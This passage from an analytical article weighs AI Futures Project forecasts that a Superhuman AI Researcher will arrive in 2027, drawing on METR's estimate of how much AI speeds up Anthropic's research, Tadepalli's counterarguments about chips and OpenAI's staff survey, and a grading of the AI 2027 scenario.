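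In the fourth, the forecasters note that each extra point on the Capabilities Index must recently have increased AI's help by a larger factor than earlier points did, and they extend that growth in a straight line. They get December 2027 if staff reports are accurate, and July if AI gave no meaningful help until a year ago.

Tom Davidson's toy model forecasts superintelligence in around a year if software improvements alone can keep progress accelerating. In their 2025 model, Davidson and Houlden estimated only about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at first. Because the toy model's forecast assumes that software improvements can sustain acceleration, it isn't evidence that they can.

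Most of these dates fall within a year of each other, but they are based on much of the same data. Several are extrapolated from what happened at Anthropic over the past year. If that year was exceptional, perhaps because the company had just hired many people or started using a lot more chips, those dates would all be too early.

#### Filtering the simulations

For the last row of the table, Lifland and colleagues kept the AI Futures Model and its input ranges unchanged. They ran the simulations and discarded those that didn't match a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026. In the remaining simulations, the median arrival date for SAR was February 2027, three months later.

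This is earlier than the date from simply extrapolating research taste, for two reasons. In the median surviving simulation, AI already had the taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. In the simulations, automation also speeds up progress further, which the extrapolation leaves out.

The forecasters then also required AI's speed-up to have been 1.2x in May. This made the dates later, because the speed-up in simulations that passed the first filter had typically grown faster than from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months. Even that rate is rapid, with the gain over 1x doubling about every 3.3 months. Many of these simulations were evidently still in that faster growth, which helps explain why they reached the SAR so soon.

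Filtering is a sensible way to use new evidence if the model is sound and the new number is accurate, but neither is certain here. A simulation usually reaches 1.7x by November only if several inputs are at the aggressive ends of their ranges, and those inputs also speed up everything afterwards. If the model missed the speed-up because one of its equations is wrong, filtering will change the inputs and leave the equation uncorrected. If overall progress was only 1.3 times as fast, which METR wouldn't have found surprising, AI's 80% share of the increase comes to about 1.24x, and the filter selected the wrong simulations.

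After weighing all the methods, the forecasters said a SAR would likely arrive at some point in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They did not adopt the February date. In August, even Kokotajlo had given a SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028. That estimate relies on the disputed step from AI research to other fields.

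The new headline is about the SAR, whereas August's was about the AC. In the AI Futures Model, a SAR must also be an AC, so a forecast of a SAR in 2027 implies an AC by then, rather than in 2030, which was Lifland's median three months earlier.

### Where the model may have gone wrong

Lifland and colleagues considered changes to the model's inputs and structure, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. One of the main problems they suspect is how the model treats coding when AI is close to the AC level.

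The equations for experiment throughput give a reason to doubt that stage. In the earlier example, with equal weights for coding and experiment compute, software improves 2.05 times as fast only when a company has about 21 times its original coding labour. Kokotajlo's August estimate of the coding labour multiple for the AC itself was 20. So unless research taste also improves, the model produces a 1.7x overall speed-up only once coding is almost fully automated. If AI already has a median researcher's taste, which raises the company's average taste by 12%, about 13 times the original coding labour is enough.

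METR didn't describe a company that had reached that point. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life". This leaves three possibilities. Anthropic may be closer to an AC than it looks from outside. AI that automates only part of coding may help research more than the equations allow, for example by making it worth trying ideas that nobody would previously have spent two days on. Or AI's contribution may be well below 1.7x.

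Like the AI Futures Project, Greenblatt was surprised. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026. Mowshowitz found the surprise hard to understand, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. But the August forecasts came before that documentation.

### How much of the acceleration did AI cause?

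Tadepalli had written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings. Two weeks after the assessment, he argued that people had changed their forecasts too quickly.

One of his objections is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in the compute Anthropic spends on experiments. Cotra's calculation and Tadepalli's own earlier one had assumed that experiment compute stayed on its old trend. If Anthropic had twice as much as that trend implies, Greenblatt's model gives a 1.24-fold increase in overall progress without any help from AI.

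The extra chips also reduce the help from AI needed to explain the rest. Under Greenblatt's formula, with the same two-thirds share for software as before, a 1.9-fold overall speed-up requires researchers to work 4.7 times as fast if experiment compute is on trend, but only 2.7 times as fast if it is twice the trend.

Tadepalli has no figures for Anthropic's experiment compute, but argues that a company whose researchers have become more productive would be foolish not to give them more chips. In a follow-up, he calculates that if Anthropic increased its R&D compute in proportion to AI's help, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. Under Greenblatt's formula alone, labour would account for 55% of the acceleration if labour and compute increased equally, so a share below half requires either a third cause, such as hiring, or a different formula. Both shares are well below METR's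 80%.

Some of this disagreement is about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought more chips for experiments because AI had made its researchers faster, AI caused the purchase too, in the sense that the company wouldn't have made it otherwise. METR may have been thinking of causes in that way. But a takeoff forecast needs to separate the effect of AI researchers from the effect of extra chips. A company can copy its AI researchers as often as it likes, but it can raise experiment compute above trend only by buying more chips or taking them from customers and training runs. An acceleration that needs extra compute as well as AI researchers will be harder to sustain.

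#### Would staff rather lose AI or their colleagues?

Under Tadepalli's earlier explainer, AI would have to make researchers 7 times as fast to speed up overall progress about 1.6-fold. He now thinks this can't be right, because it implies that Anthropic should be willing to give up implausibly much to keep its AI. Under the AI Futures Model's square-root rule, doubling everyone's speed is worth having four times as many people, so making everyone 7 times as fast is worth having 49 times as many. Anthropic should then prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing AI. By Greenblatt's formula, it should also prefer losing 91% of its experiment compute. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree to either trade.

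The 98% depends heavily on the square-root rule. If a team of seven did seven times the work of one person, the figure would be 86%, which is still a large share of a company's researchers to do without.

OpenAI surveyed its own staff, and Tadepalli reports the results from the company's November account. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025. Giving up 40% of headcount implies that the AI is worth 1.67 times as many people (1/0.6), and the square root of 1.67 is about 1.3. The compute answer also gives about 1.3x. At that level, AI's help to researchers would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be slightly higher.

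These answers are probably better evidence than a poll asking people how many times faster they feel. A question about giving up colleagues makes people think about everything those colleagues do, and asking for a multiple encourages large answers. Tadepalli says someone who reports being 12 times as productive might hesitate to claim an improvement of 1,100%. He cites his own review of METR's assessment, which he wrote in eight hours instead of a full week. That was a fivefold gain on that job, but he doesn't think AI makes all his work five times as fast.

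Still, 1.3x is the gain over GPT-5.2, which already helped with research. If GPT-5.2 made OpenAI's researchers 1.5 times as fast as they would be without AI, the newest models make them nearly twice as fast. Comparing new models with old ones is more or less the right test for explaining an acceleration that began in late 2025, but it leaves out what AI could already do by then, which matters for judging how close AI is to replacing researchers. People may also be reluctant to tell their employer that they would trade most of their team for AI.

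Tadepalli's account also leaves some of the acceleration unexplained. If researchers work 1.3 times as fast and have twice as much experiment compute as the trend implied, overall progress is about 1.4 times as fast. That matches METR's estimate with all developers included, but is far below 1.9. To reach 1.9 with only a 1.3x gain in researchers' speed from AI, Anthropic would have needed nearly five times as much experiment compute as its old trend implied. So if Tadepalli is right about the size of both effects, METR's main estimate of the acceleration is probably too high, or OpenAI's researchers get much less from AI than Anthropic's do.

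If OpenAI asked its staff how many engineers they would give up rather than lose AI for coding, the answers would track progress towards the Automated Coder (AC) milestone more directly than time horizons do, because the question is close to the AI Futures Project's informal test for the AC.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In its September account, OpenAI said its researchers used coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and were writing more code and running more experiments. But it didn't expect overall progress to speed up as much, because research has many other possible bottlenecks. People still set its research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

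OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This goal is later than the AI Futures Project's forecast of a SAR in 2027 and seems less demanding, since OpenAI describes a system that works under human supervision. A company's target isn't a forecast, and OpenAI did reach its "research intern" goal on time. But OpenAI's September account gives no sign that it expected a SAR in 2027.

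Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, which he and many others had thought was falling behind because OpenAI and Anthropic had better internal models to help with their research. Then its Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon models did extremely well on benchmarks. Google DeepMind's own figures on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic. If AI's help now mainly determined which company was ahead, a company with weaker AI shouldn't have been able to catch up.

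This comparison is weaker evidence than the survey. Tadepalli acknowledges that public models don't show how far apart the companies' internal models are. A company could also make up for less help from AI with more chips or better ideas, and the comparison can't separate these factors from the effect of automation. Still, it is evidence against the view that a small lead in automation already guarantees a growing lead.

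### Grading the AI 2027 scenario

The AI Futures Project has also compared events with the AI 2027 scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated the pace of real progress relative to the scenario for each numerical prediction, and put the overall pace at roughly 65% of the scenario's. Most of the descriptive predictions, such as AI agents that impressed people but remained unreliable, were on schedule.

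The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions by category before averaging, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered that a worse guide.

The categories varied widely:

| Measure | Scenario | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
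| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date of a $500 billion company valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |

METR's 80% time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical AI 2027 model run, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the line on the widely shared graph, a line the model hadn't produced. Compute had mostly kept up with the forecast, though Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that no company had yet done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025.

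The forecasters estimated that AI was helping with software research less than the scenario had predicted, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much it helped in early 2025. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the scenario's starting point.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of filling 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected training compute and staff numbers to grow more slowly. A preliminary update in July raised the estimate of the pace to about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%. At that pace, without allowing for slower growth in chips and staff, takeoff would begin between March and October 2027 and end between spring 2028 and early 2029.

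In August, reality was behind the scenario on average, but by November it was five months ahead on one measure. These results are compatible because the grading covers how far many measures have moved since early 2025, while the November figure measures how much AI is speeding up progress now. That speedup is the hardest measure to observe. It was behind schedule in February because the forecasters had revised their view of the past, and it could fall behind again if Tadepalli is right about the chips.

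### How the forecasts have moved

The next table lists the main forecasts in order, with the milestone for each. All dates are medians except those for November 2026. The 2025 entries marked TED-AI were forecasts of artificial general intelligence, which the AI Futures Project treats as equivalent.

Only rows with the same milestone are directly comparable. Both forecasters moved their forecasts for TED-AI later during 2025 and their forecasts for the AC earlier during 2026. Since August 2026 the forecasts have assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The AI Futures Project explained at the time that Kokotajlo's changes in April reflected several months of unexpectedly fast progress in coding. The November change, by contrast, relied most on one assessment of a single company.

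| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman Coder | – | 2030 | Jurkovic 2028, FutureSearch 2033 |
| April 2025 | TED-AI | 2028 | 2031 | – |
| July 2025 | TED-AI | – | 2033 | – |
| August 2025 | TED-AI | End of 2029 | – | – |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
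| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | Halstead January 2029 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | – | – |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | Halstead likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 (range across forecasters) | Same range | Same range |
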